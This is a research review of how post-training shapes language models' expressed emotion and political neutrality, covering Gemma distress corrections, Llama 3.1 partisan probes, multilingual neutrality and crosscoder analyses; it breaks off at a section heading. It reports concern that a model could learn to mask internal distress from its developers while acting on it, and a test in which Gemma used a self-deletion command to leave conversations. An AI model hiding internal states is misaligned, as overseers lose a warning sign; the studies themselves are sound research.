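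Post-training therefore does not always dampen emotion. Claude's post-training moved it towards low-arousal emotions, while Gemma's made it more likely to express mounting distress when users rejected its answers. The effect can also differ between tasks within one model family. Li and colleagues found that tuning removed agitated emotion from Gemma 3's stories, even though it seems to have made the model more distressed as an assistant. A uniform increase or decrease in emotion could not produce both results.

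The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show whether safety training contributed to either change. Soligo and colleagues had no access to Google's intermediate checkpoints or training details. They suggest studying OLMo, whose post-training reduced distress effectively.

Dhoot and Shah, in *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, found that Google's Gemma 4 was much less frustrated than Gemma 3, but they don't know what Google changed. *the word upset makes models act upset* describes a test of 18 models in which a user refused all day to supply data the model needed. The refusals alone had little effect on tone, but once the instructions or the conversation mentioned being upset, Google's recent Gemini models sounded the most distressed.

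### A correction from 280 pairs

Soligo and colleagues used DPO to correct the tuned Gemma model. To get calm replies, they added reassurance to the puzzle prompts, for example by telling the model that solving a puzzle and proving it impossible were both wins. Even then, 10.5% of replies scored 5 or more. They kept only conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1, then removed the reassurance from the prompts. They paired each calm reply with one that scored 3 or more on the same puzzle at the same turn.

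They trained once on 280 of these pairs, in 35 batches of eight, updating only adapters (small sets of weights added to the model) and leaving the original weights fixed. The average share of high-frustration replies across the tests fell from 35% to 0.3%. All the training pairs came from number puzzles, but the improvement carried over to text questions, hostile users, longer conversations and tests in which another model improvised ways to provoke negative emotion.

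A mild but consistent preference was evidently enough for the training to work, because the difference between the paired replies was often small. Two thirds of the rejected replies scored only 3, and about 12% scored 5 or more. Some of the "calm" replies were still quite emotional, including one that scored 0 and contained the line "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase".

The corrected model does not seem emotionally flat. Its most frustrated reply to a long puzzle conversation began "You are relentless, and I appreciate that!" The correction did not lower its scores on tests of mathematics, science, general reasoning and truthfulness, or on EmoBench, which tests whether a model understands emotions and can apply that understanding. None of these tests measures how vividly a model writes, so we don't know whether the correction would make a eulogy or an angry letter less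 vivid.

Supervised training on 650 calm replies mixed with 500 ordinary examples did not reduce Gemma's distress. A second dataset, written in the voice of an enthusiastic teacher, slightly increased it. In the test with hostile users, average reply length rose from 447 words to 836 with the first dataset and 1,074 with the second, while the DPO model's replies averaged 433. Soligo and colleagues suspect that longer replies gave the model more opportunities to express emotion. The scoring would add to this effect, because the judge rates only the most negative quote, and a longer reply has more chances to include a very negative one.

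Other researchers have since made training on calm replies work. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, gave Gemma 3 27B conversations full of rejections and trained it to answer as calmly as it would if the user had just asked the question. They compared this with three methods that try to make the model's internal activations match those from the fresh question. The table shows the share of replies scoring 5 or more after 20 turns:

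| Training | WildChat requests | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4% | 46.7% |
| Calm replies | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Matching the residual stream | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| Matching attention patterns | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Matching activations in the feed-forward layers | 88.8% | 94.7% |

The calm examples in Soligo and colleagues' supervised training came from conversations that had been calm throughout. The model therefore saw few examples of staying calm after a conversation had gone badly, which may be why the training failed.

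Matching activations probably failed because most of a long conversation has no counterpart in the fresh question. Gautam and colleagues add that these methods change the whole activation, although only a small part of it may matter for frustration. Changing a model's internals directly is therefore not necessarily a deeper or better correction than training its output.

They also tested the calm-reply model on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, but report the result in two conflicting ways. According to their appendix and Shah's post, refusals rose from 49% to 87%. The main text gives the same figures as the rate of successful attacks, which would mean the model became much less safe. The appendix is probably right, because it analyses the refusals in detail and gives a refusal rate of 65% for the model trained on ordinary instructions. If so, calming Gemma made it safer on this test,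 although training it on ordinary instructions had some of the same effect.

Soligo and colleagues' correction prevents distress from building up but doesn't reliably end it. They took replies that had scored 7 or more, removed the last 200 tokens, paraphrased the rest and had the corrected model continue. In 38% of cases, the new text still scored 5 or more. That rate was lower than the uncorrected model's but similar to the base model's, and none of the models recovered consistently. The training evidently did not erase the model's ability to produce distressed text.

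### Which layers the correction needs

The correction could have weakened Gemma's internal representation of distress or only disconnected it from the output. To find out which, Soligo and colleagues repeated the DPO training with adapters on only some of Gemma's 62 layers.

Adapters on the last 20 layers did not reduce distress enough, while adapters on the last 30 worked nearly as well as adapters on all layers. The researchers then trained adapters on small groups of layers. Layers 25 to 30 and layers 30 to 35, each trained separately, came closest to the full correction, with average frustration below 1.1 on every test. Layers 20 to 25 and 35 to 40 worked slightly less well, and adapters on layers 40 to 50 had little effect.

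The experiment is good evidence that the correction doesn't only filter wording in the final layers, at least for this dataset and amount of training. If it did, training the last layers should have been enough, but it wasn't. A lack of trainable weights can't explain this, because training a handful of middle layers worked better than training the last 20.

Training the middle layers could reduce the model's distress, or it could teach the model to withhold that distress. The middle layers may also determine how the model will respond, including whether it will voice a feeling, before the later layers begin to choose words. Both explanations predict that training the middle layers will work and training the late ones won't, so the result does not show that the distress went away.

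Changing layers 30 to 35 was sufficient, but changing several other groups of layers worked nearly as well, so the experiment also doesn't show that distress is located there. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found that DPO can work through small changes spread across a whole network. In four models, the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity accounted for only about 2% to 24% of the reduction in toxic output. The full correction in Gemma may be just as spread out.

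### Measuring emotion through the vocabulary

Soligo and colleagues' second test measured emotion inside the model. They went through Gemma's vocabulary and found about 1,200 tokens that describe anger, surprise, disgust, joy, fear or sadness. At each layer, they applied the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for every possible next token. This shows which words the activation favours before the model has finished processing it. Leaving out some rescaling, the measure is

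$$z_t(h)=\frac{w_t\cdot h-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},\qquad E_k(h)=\frac{1}{|T_k|}\sum_{t\in T_k} z_t(h)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $w_t$ is the output vector for token $t$, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score on 500 WildChat samples. $T_k$ is the set of tokens for emotion $k$. A result of 1 means that these tokens score, on average, one standard deviation above their WildChat means. For whole conversations, the researchers also removed the part of the scores shared with random tokens, because all the scores tended to rise and fall together.

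Both versions of Gemma processed the same frustrated replies. Across 12 conversations, readings for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 in the original model and 0.5 in the corrected one. The original model's readings were already high 20 to 40 tokens before the first emotional phrase. In one 12,000-token conversation, its anger reading averaged 0.6 by the end of the first turn, while no negative emotion exceeded 0.2 in the corrected model.

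These readings support the layer experiment because they fell in the middle of the network as well as at the end. The measure should be usable in the middle layers. Hollowell found that vocabulary readings in Gemma 2 27B were noisy and became legible only at layers 22 to 26 of 46, or about layers 30 to 35 in Gemma 3, so readings from much earlier layers would mean little.

The drop could be a shift or compression, and distinguishing them would require readings on non-distressed text too. It doesn't fit pure disconnection.

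However, $E_k$ rises when the activation favours emotional words, and DPO trained the model to use fewer of them, so a model that had merely learned to withhold distress could show the same fall. Any part of $h$ at right angles to all the emotional words' output vectors leaves $E_k$ unchanged, so the measure can't detect an emotion represented there. Sofroniew and colleagues' deflection vectors, which represent emotions that a speaker feels but does not show, would better test whether the model is withholding distress. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect because a reading can be checked only against the sentiment of the text.

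A fall in the readings could also mean that the model represents the situation differently. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that emotion vectors may track circumstances, such as having no viable way forward, rather than a state that drives behaviour. If the original Gemma represented a rejection as a personal failure and the corrected one represents it as a normal part of solving a puzzle, the corrected model would have less distress to hide.

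Gemma may also have kept the ability to produce distress after training, since a distressed opening still led to more distress 38% of the time. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO taught an earlier model to bypass its toxicity vectors, which researchers could easily reactivate. Something similar may have happened in Gemma.

Behaviour can provide evidence of distress that a model's tone hides. Gautam and colleagues told Gemma that it could end the conversation by typing a command to delete itself. Before it was trained on calm replies, Gemma did so in 42% of WildChat conversations and 47% of puzzle conversations. Afterwards, it did so in 2% and 0%. A model that only hid its distress might still have used the command. But the training may also have discouraged the command directly, as another unusual output. Nobody has reported this test for the DPO-corrected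 model or measured emotion inside the model trained on calm replies.

### Hidden emotions and the right amount of calm

Soligo and colleagues think their correction reduced Gemma's internal negative emotions, and in a post about *Gemma Needs Help*, they say that Gemma does not seem capable of strategically masking its internal states. But they warn against relying on this kind of fix, because a more capable model might learn to stop expressing anger at a user while still representing it, and then act on it in unsafe and unpredictable ways. Training a model to sound calm in its written reasoning would be especially risky, because developers could lose a useful warning sign. The researchers would prefer to produce stable emotions during post-training in the first place, and to use interpretability to check that a model's internal and expressed emotions match.

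The limited evidence from Gemma 4 shows a mismatch in the opposite direction. When Dhoot and Shah kept rejecting its answers, its replies expressed more frustration while its written reasoning stayed unemotional. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both. The error bars were wide. Written reasoning also doesn't necessarily reveal a model's internal state, so reading it may not be enough to tell whether the emotion in the replies has an internal counterpart.

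Soligo and colleagues also doubt that near-zero expression is the right target, even though they use it as the target in their tests. Some negative emotion may be appropriate when a user is hostile, and it is unclear whether removing it would be best for users, for stable behaviour or for the model's own welfare, if it has any. Their scale measures only negative emotion, so it can't show when a reply is too calm, and a model that responded to a user's grief with no emotion at all would get a perfect score of 0.

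## Llama 3.1: political slant before and after tuning

Tuned models often answer political questions in full without taking a side. To find out why, Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam concludes that tuning left the model's knowledge of partisanship intact, but narrowed its internal signal of partisan slant and stopped that signal from affecting the text. The evidence that the knowledge survives is good. The evidence for narrowing is weaker, because the two versions probably received their prompts in different formats. Tam's earlier experiments are evidence against the claim that the signal no longer affects the text at all.

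Slant here means how Republican or Democratic a text sounds, which is different from valence. A tribute to Bernie Sanders and an attack on Donald Trump both lean left, but one is positive and the other negative. Tam's results therefore can't directly show what tuning does to emotion. They are still a useful comparison because partisan writing contains strong judgements, and the tuned model stops making them while still addressing the prompt. Party is also easier to label than emotion because a politician's party is on record.

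### A probe trained on tweets

Tam built the probe for an earlier study, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), which used only the tuned model. Tam trained it on 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023, recording the model's activations at the last token of each tweet. At every layer, Tam fitted a logistic regression to predict the author's party from these activations. The fitted weights give a direction $\hat\omega$, and a text's score is the projection of its activation $h$ onto that direction, $s=h\cdot\hat\omega$. Positive scores lean Republican and negative scores lean Democratic.

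At layer 18 of 32, the probe reached an AUC of 0.935 in cross-validation. AUC is the probability that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one, so 0.5 is chance. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets carry no partisan signal, but the activations seem to contain more information about party than the model's answers do. The probe may rely partly on vocabulary, since the two parties favour different words. Even so, post-training can't have completely erased the information about party, because the probe works on a model that has already been through it.

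A direction computed as a difference of averages did much worse, with an AUC of 0.715, and this gap matters for the comparison with the base model.

### Scores and text before and after tuning

To compare the two versions of the model, Tam wrote 84 unfinished sentences about contested policies, history, science and everyday subjects such as cooking a steak. Tam ran all of them through both versions and projected the layer 18 activations onto the same direction.

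| Partisan score over 84 prompts | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The completions also changed. "Abortion access in America should be..." scored −0.486 in the base model, which continued with "a right, not a privilege" and a complaint about the shortage of abortion providers. The tuned model called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic" and summarized the main arguments neutrally. "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." had the highest base score. The base model completed it in the think tank's own voice, listing free enterprise, limited government and a strong national defence. The tuned model introduced the Foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

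The Heritage prompt is an outlier, nearly five standard deviations above the base model's mean. Based on the published figures, it accounts for more than a quarter of the base model's variance. Without it, the standard deviation would fall from 0.235 to about 0.20, still almost three times the tuned model's. This one prompt therefore doesn't explain the narrowing, although it exaggerates the drop in range.

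These readings suggest compression with a small shift, as the first section defines those terms. Disconnection alone should have left the tuned model's readings similar to the base model's, and it didn't. Tam's claim that tuning cut the path to the output therefore depends on the steering experiments.

The scores are also doubtful measures of slant on these prompts. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets −0.086. The tuned model's average over the 84 prompts was 0.169, about twice the Republican figure, even though Tam judged all its replies balanced. The base model's score for the Heritage prompt was about 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet. A probe fitted to finished tweets evidently responds to something besides partisanship when applied to unfinished sentences.

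### Other possible reasons for the narrower range

Tam doesn't say whether the tuned model received its prompts in a chat template, but the replies suggest that it did. The base model continued from the last word of each prompt, while the tuned model usually started over, as an assistant does when answering a message (for example, "Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform").

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, explains that the chat format uses special header tokens to mark who is speaking. If Tam took the reading just before the reply, the tuned model's last token would have been the same marker on every prompt, while the base model's would have been a word such as "promotes", "would" or "be". Suppose the score is the sum of a part $a$ that depends on the last token and a part $c$ that depends on the rest of the prompt. If the two vary independently,

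$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(c)$$

When all the prompts end in the same token, $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ is zero, so the range would narrow even if tuning had changed nothing. The last word would need to contribute a standard deviation of about 0.22 to explain the whole fall from 0.235 to 0.070. That seems high, since "be" is a common ending and the abortion prompt still scored far from the mean, but the effect could account for part of the fall.

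The marker reading also comes from a different point in the text than the base model's reading. Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings just before Claude's reply reflected the tone of the coming reply more than the user's mood. If Llama is similar, low variation at the marker could mean that the model was about to give a neutral explanation on every prompt. The base model's reading would instead come from the middle of a sentence that already leaned one way.

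The choice of probe creates a separate problem. Logistic regression finds the combination of activations that best separates the parties, partly by cancelling irrelevant variation. Suppose that in the tuned model one coordinate holds the partisan signal plus an irrelevant quantity $n$, and another holds $n$ alone. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves the signal. If the base model's second coordinate holds $1.5n$ instead, the same subtraction leaves the signal minus $0.5n$. The base model's scores will then spread out more, even though its partisan signal is equally strong.

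The gap between the AUCs of 0.935 and 0.715 suggests that the probe depends on this kind of cancellation. Tam interprets the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, which may also be true. In the later paper, Tam warns that the base model's scores should not be taken as partisan and that measuring its slant would require a probe trained on that model. This is a serious limitation because the main result is a difference between the two sets of scores.

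A better experiment would test both models in both formats and score every result with two probes, one fitted to each model. If the tuned model's range stayed narrow in all four comparisons, compression would be the most likely explanation. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) makes the task more comparable by putting human survey answers in the prompt as examples, so that base and tuned models can both answer a political questionnaire. The paper found that instruction tuning can change the direction of a model's political bias, which a study of the spread of scores alone would miss.

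### Silent policy features and a formal register

Tam also trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 18 activations from the tweets. It has 32,768 features and sets all but the 64 strongest to zero for any text. Tam identified five features with clear political content by reading the tweets that activated them most. The features covered attacks on the Biden administration, progressive advocacy, Republican opposition, crime and inflation, and social justice.

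In the base model, these features were active on a few of the 84 prompts. The anti-Biden feature was active on the Heritage prompt. The social justice feature was active on six prompts, but three of those were about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car. In the tuned model, none of the five features was active on any prompt. The tuned model used only 244 different features across the 84 prompts, compared with 706 in the base model. On an average prompt, the two versions shared 18 of their 64 active features.

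Tam describes the policy features as absent from the tuned model, but the autoencoder was almost certainly trained on that model. The five features have the same numbers and party splits as those in *The Amplifying Mirror*, where Tam trained the autoencoder on the tuned model. Feature numbers are arbitrary, so a new autoencoder would be very unlikely to reproduce them. If the features came from the tuned model, that model must activate them when it reads partisan tweets. They were inactive on these prompts at the point where Tam measured them.

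The autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features, so a feature that ranks 65th reads as zero, just as an absent one does. Tam stresses that the features were not merely weakened, but compression could push a weak policy feature just below the cut-off and produce the same zero. Comparing feature strengths before the cut-off is applied would show whether the features were absent or only weaker.

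The smaller number of features could also come from the prompt format. If all 84 prompts ended in the same marker, features that respond to the marker would fill many of the 64 places every time, and fewer distinct features would appear. The count therefore isn't independent evidence that tuning simplified how the model represents politics.

Feature 32143, which Tam interprets as formal register, is more relevant to flat tone. The tweets that activate it most strongly include numbered points, citations, statistics and the language of official investigations, on subjects from border security to civil rights. Eighteen of these tweets came from Republicans and two from Democrats. Tam therefore argues that the tuned model's positive scores reflect a formal style that Republicans happened to use more often in this collection.

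To test this idea, Tam split the tuned model's average score of 0.169 into parts:

| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant term in the autoencoder | 0.114 |
| Active features | 0.041 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.013 |

Feature 32143, the register feature, supplied about 79% of the net contribution from active features and was the largest contributor on every prompt except the one about steak. That net contribution is only 0.041 because features pushing in opposite directions nearly cancel, with 0.232 on the Republican side and −0.191 on the Democratic side. The register feature adds roughly 0.03, which is only about 14% of the Republican push.

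Tam attributes the constant to the average position of congressional tweets on the partisan axis. That can't be right if all the scores use the same scale, because an average of tweets must fall between the Democratic mean of −0.086 and the Republican mean of 0.080. The constant also need not equal the average, since the features contribute to the average too. Most of the positive offset therefore remains unexplained.

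The evidence that tuning encourages a formal register comes more from the text than from this calculation. Feature 32143 was active at a fairly steady level, between 0.9 and 1.6, across very different subjects. It could be responding to the start of an assistant's reply, which is usually formal. A good test would be to remove the feature and check whether the replies become livelier. This would also address flat tone more directly than any test of political party, because experiments by Du, Shi and colleagues showed that register can vary separately from positive or negative judgement.

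### Steering with single features

To test whether the political features still affect the text, Tam steered both models with five of them: the anti-Biden feature, the progressive feature, Feature 32143, and two others that Tam also classed as register. A sixth condition used the whole partisan direction. Tam ran each condition on 12 prompts at five strengths, including zero, which produced 360 outputs from each model.

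The clearest contrast came from the prompt "DEI programs in the federal government are...", where DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. Without steering, the base model's output described such programmes as "not only a good idea" but the law. With strong steering along the anti-Biden feature, its output described them as "a joke". Under the same steering, the tuned model's output described how the programmes promote respect for employees' differences.

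The other published examples are less striking. The base model already approved of DEI programmes and abortion without steering, and a push along the progressive feature made it call the first a moral imperative and the second a right. Steering also had some effect on the tuned model. With the progressive push, its description of DEI programmes mentioned "historical and systemic barriers" facing marginalised groups, while the anti-Biden push produced blander language about the work environment. Tam calls this a subtle shift in framing. For a study of tone, it may matter as much as an open change of position, and measuring it would require blind ratings of all the outputs, not a few examples.

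Tam argues that the tuned model's representation still moves under steering, because the partisan score changes by the same amount in both models, and that only the step from representation to text has failed. But the equal change is a matter of algebra. If a researcher adds $\alpha$ units of a feature direction $\hat d$, the new score is

$$(h+\alpha\hat d)\cdot\hat\omega=h\cdot\hat\omega+\alpha\,(\hat d\cdot\hat\omega)$$

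The last term doesn't depend on $h$, so the change would be the same in any model, or even if $h$ were a list of random numbers. Tam acknowledges that the change depends only on this product but still uses it as evidence that the representations respond.

A useful measurement would follow the push into later layers. Let $h'_\ell$ and $h_\ell$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ with and without steering at layer 18, and let $\omega_\ell$ be a partisan probe for that layer. Then

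$$\Delta_\ell=(h'_\ell-h_\ell)\cdot\omega_\ell$$

shows how much of the push survives. If $\Delta_\ell$ faded quickly in the tuned model but not in the base model, the later layers would be cancelling the signal. If it survived almost to the end while the text stayed neutral, the case for disconnection would be much stronger. Tam has already trained probes at every layer of the tuned model, so only the base model's are missing.

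The single-feature pushes were also weak tests of the full partisan direction. At the highest strength, the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46, while a push along the full direction moved it by 12. Most of the anti-Biden push was therefore not along the partisan axis. Tam reports how the full push changed the scores but gives no examples of the resulting text. Such examples would be the best evidence on whether the path from this direction to the model's output is cut.

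### Pushing along the whole direction

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam used 150 political prompts and shifted the tuned model's layer 18 activations along the full partisan direction by 15% to 30% of their length. In another condition, Tam removed the partisan component instead.

| Prompt | Component removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | "be a step back for patient care" | Comprehensive insurance for every American | "be a nightmare for taxpayers" |
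| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the Senate | "a champion of the working class" | "the radical left" |
| Repealing Obamacare would | "lead to a public health crisis" | A "reckless" move | Higher costs for people with existing conditions |

When pushed along the axis, the tuned model answered the first two prompts with the kind of committed, partisan text it avoided in the later study, so the path from slant to output can't be fully cut. The steering was imprecise, since a push to the right still produced an argument against repealing Obamacare. It also made the model invent quotations from real politicians, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to restore a more committed tone this way. Tam didn't compare these pushes with equally long pushes in random directions, so some of the disruption may not be specific to partisanship.

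*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that political representations can still affect a model's choices after tuning. The researchers steered the same tuned model by changing the outputs of 256 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and asked it to agree or disagree with the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. In English, its answers moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the instructions. The test allows no balanced answers, so this result doesn't show that the representations would change the tone of an essay.

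The same model seems responsive in these experiments and resistant in the later one. The single features may be too narrow to have much effect, but the prompt format may also matter. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the tuned model continued each sentence directly, as a base model would, which suggests that Tam used raw text. Even with the partisan component removed, it wrote that Medicare for All would be a step back for patient care. In the later study, the model received the same opening words without steering and wrote a neutral description of a healthcare proposal.

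Neutrality may therefore come partly from the assistant role that the chat format triggers. Outside that format, the tuned model seems able to write like a partisan columnist. The evidence is indirect, because removing the partisan component could itself have disturbed the text. Running the 84 prompts through the unsteered tuned model as raw text would easily settle the question. If the output were partisan, we would not need to assume that tuning had removed anything.

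Tam recognises that the direction can still be used and calls the model's neutrality a mask. Tam also warns that a model could become partisan again if it inferred a user's politics over a long conversation. That is plausible, but Tam produced the partisan text in both studies by changing activations directly, so neither study shows that a user's ordinary remarks would shift the activations far enough to have the same effect.

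### What kind of training made the replies neutral

Tam credits the change sometimes to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and sometimes to alignment training in general, and notes that Llama 3.1 used DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's developers ran six rounds of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They produced many of the supervised examples by rejection sampling, in which the current model generates 10 to 30 replies to a prompt and a reward model selects the best. They also tried PPO, the reinforcement learning method from the summarisation study, but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better. Human preferences therefore shaped the model through the choice of examples and pairs rather than through a reinforcement learning stage.

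Several of these steps could have made the tone more formal for reasons unrelated to safety. The developers filtered out training data with too many emojis or exclamation marks and limited phrases such as "I'm sorry". In later rounds, they instructed the model to write its sampled replies in a desirable tone and style. They also had earlier versions of Llama 3 rate general English examples, partly on tone and presentation, and used the ratings to help decide which to keep.

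For DPO, Meta used only pairs in which annotators had rated one reply "better" or "significantly better" than the other. A slight preference for calm wording would not have been enough to include a pair. DPO could still have made the model calmer if the replies that annotators clearly preferred for other reasons also tended to be calmer.

The steak prompt suggests that the tuned model's balanced style extends beyond sensitive subjects. Tam treats it as a control because both versions gave practical advice and had similar scores. But the base model recommended only one method, searing the steak and finishing it in the oven, while the tuned model described the best method as "a matter of personal preference" and listed several, much as it listed opinions on abortion. This is only one prompt, but it fits the pattern in Claude, where post-training changed emotion readings on neutral prompts as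 well as charged ones.

Tam compared only the first and last versions, so couldn't identify which stage caused the change. For other kinds of bias, the supervised stage can matter most. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often a misleading cue in the prompt made a model wrongly answer a question it could otherwise answer correctly. The rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised tuning. A probe for this behaviour worked about as well at that point (AUC 0.755) as in the final model (0.759). Repeating Tam's measurements on a model with public checkpoints, such as Tülu 3, would show whether political neutrality also appears that early, but it wouldn't separate the effect of safety examples from that of the other supervised data.

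### Neutrality changes with the language

Tam's examples are all in English, and Tam judged neutrality by reading the replies. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, measured it across 16 languages and 14 political and social topics. For each language and topic, each of 11 tuned models wrote ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten under neutral instructions. The researchers converted the passages into vectors with separate embedding models and fitted a probe to the supporting and opposing ones. A neutral passage with vector $x$ then received the score

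$$s(x)=2\sigma(x\cdot\hat\beta)-1$$

where $\hat\beta$ holds the probe's weights and $\sigma$ is the function used in the DPO loss. The score runs from −1, fully opposing, to +1, fully supporting. Its average is the model's "neutral point" for that language and topic.

Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in neutral points, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Most of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language had a fixed lean that a developer could subtract. The models also had similar patterns, and the average pattern of ten models predicted that of the eleventh with a mean correlation of 0.61.

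These percentages describe a small part of the variation, because about 88% of it came from differences between prompts with the same model, language and topic. That is a reason for caution about studies such as Tam's, where each subject may appear in only one wording. Translation could explain some of the language effect, because Amayuelas and colleagues used a single translation of each phrase. Replacing one word with a near-synonym in the same language moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model.

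Gurgurov and colleagues tested the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which was not among the 11 models, in 14 languages. On the social half of the Political Compass Test, its answers differed significantly in 19 of the 91 language pairs. Steering directions from English text also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but sometimes made many of them unusable. When the model was steered towards liberal answers in Turkish, about 33 of its 62 answers were unusable, compared with fewer than one before steering.

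Amayuelas and colleagues also found that models hedge more when opposing a position than when supporting it. A judge model rated the opposing passages as more hedged by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, and the difference appeared in every language. When the judge found a pair of passages uneven, it picked the supporting side as the one that had received more help 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. Gender, immigration and climate change were the most uneven topics. A model can therefore sound measured throughout while weakening one side's case more than the other's.

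None of the 11 models was a base model, and the probes were applied to finished text rather than the activations that produced it. The study therefore can't show whether tuning caused these differences or they came from the text the models learned from. Its results still complicate any attempt to correct flat tone with a fixed adjustment. An adjustment that makes English replies on immigration suitably forceful could be too strong in Thai, or make English replies on another topic less balanced.

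## Gemma 2: searching for features that tuning adds

The experiments so far measured concepts chosen in advance, such as valence, distress or partisanship, so they could miss a cause of flat tone that nobody thought to measure. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) instead compared the base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and looked for any features that only the tuned version seems to have. Their best method found 134 such features. The 15 they describe include several triggers for refusal and one for questions about the model's own feelings, but none represents muted tone or low intensity. This is only weak evidence that no such feature exists, because the method would miss several of the changes that could flatten tone.

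### One shared code and two decoders

A crosscoder gives both models the same text and takes their activations at the same layer, $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{tuned}}$. From the two together it computes a single set of feature strengths $f_i$. It then rebuilds each activation from those strengths, using a separate set of directions (a decoder) for each model:

$$h_{\text{base}}\approx b_{\text{base}}+\sum_i f_i\,u_i^{\text{base}},\qquad h_{\text{tuned}}\approx b_{\text{tuned}}+\sum_i f_i\,u_i^{\text{tuned}}$$

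If a feature matters only in the tuned model, its base direction $u_i^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to almost nothing, because it doesn't help to rebuild the base model's activations. Researchers measure this with the relative norm, which compares the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_i=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert u_i^{\text{tuned}}\rVert-\lVert u_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert u_i^{\text{tuned}}\rVert,\lVert u_i^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

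A $\Delta_i$ of 1 means the feature has no base direction, 0 means it has no tuned direction, and 0.5 means the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a feature tuned-only if $\Delta_i$ is at least 0.9, meaning the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the tuned one.

They trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on layer 13 of Gemma's 26, using a mixture of web pages and chatbot conversations. About 100 features were active on a typical token.

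### Two ways to mistake a shared feature for a new one

Earlier crosscoders used an L1 penalty to keep most features inactive. It adds the following amount to the training loss:

$$\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert u_i^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert u_i^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\big)$$

Minder and colleagues found that this penalty can make a concept look new when the base model already has it. In complete shrinkage, the concept is weaker in the base model. Setting its base direction to zero lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder learns to do that. The concept is then left in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

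In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses two features for one shared concept, one for each model. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in both models and directions of length 1. A single shared feature gives a penalty of $3\times(1+1)=6$, and two separate features give the same penalty, $3\times(1+0)+3\times(0+1)=6$. Training therefore does not favor the shared feature, and a researcher who looks at the tuned model's separate feature will wrongly think tuning created it.

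To detect both problems, the team developed a check called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly tuned-only feature and finds the multiple $\beta$ of it that best fits a set of target vectors $y(x)$:

$$\beta_i=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x\big\lVert \beta f_i(x)\,u_i^{\text{tuned}}-y(x)\big\rVert^2,\qquad \nu_i=\frac{\beta_i^{\text{base}}}{\beta_i^{\text{tuned}}}$$

With the two models' activations as targets, a ratio $\nu_i$ near 0 means that the feature belongs to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Using only the rebuilt part of each activation as the target reveals decoupling, and using the leftover part reveals shrinkage. The team counted a feature as truly specific to the tuned model if its ratio was below 0.5 for the rebuilt part and below 0.2 for the leftover part.

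They also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK training, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so it doesn't push useful base directions to shrink. It also discourages decoupling, because splitting a shared feature into a pair uses two of the limited places instead of one.

| Label | Relative norm | Features with L1 | Features with BatchTopK |
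|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Tuned-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

About 67% of the L1 crosscoder's tuned-only features had an overall ratio above 0.6, so the base model largely had them too. Only one of BatchTopK's 134 tuned-only features had a ratio that high. The pattern was the same in Llama 3.1 8B, where 13 of BatchTopK's 97 tuned-only features failed the check.

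BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared features. It chooses a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the tuned model alone. A subtle feature for tone could therefore be left out. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the features separately for each model, which produced more tuned-only features but also more decoupling.

### How much of the difference the features capture

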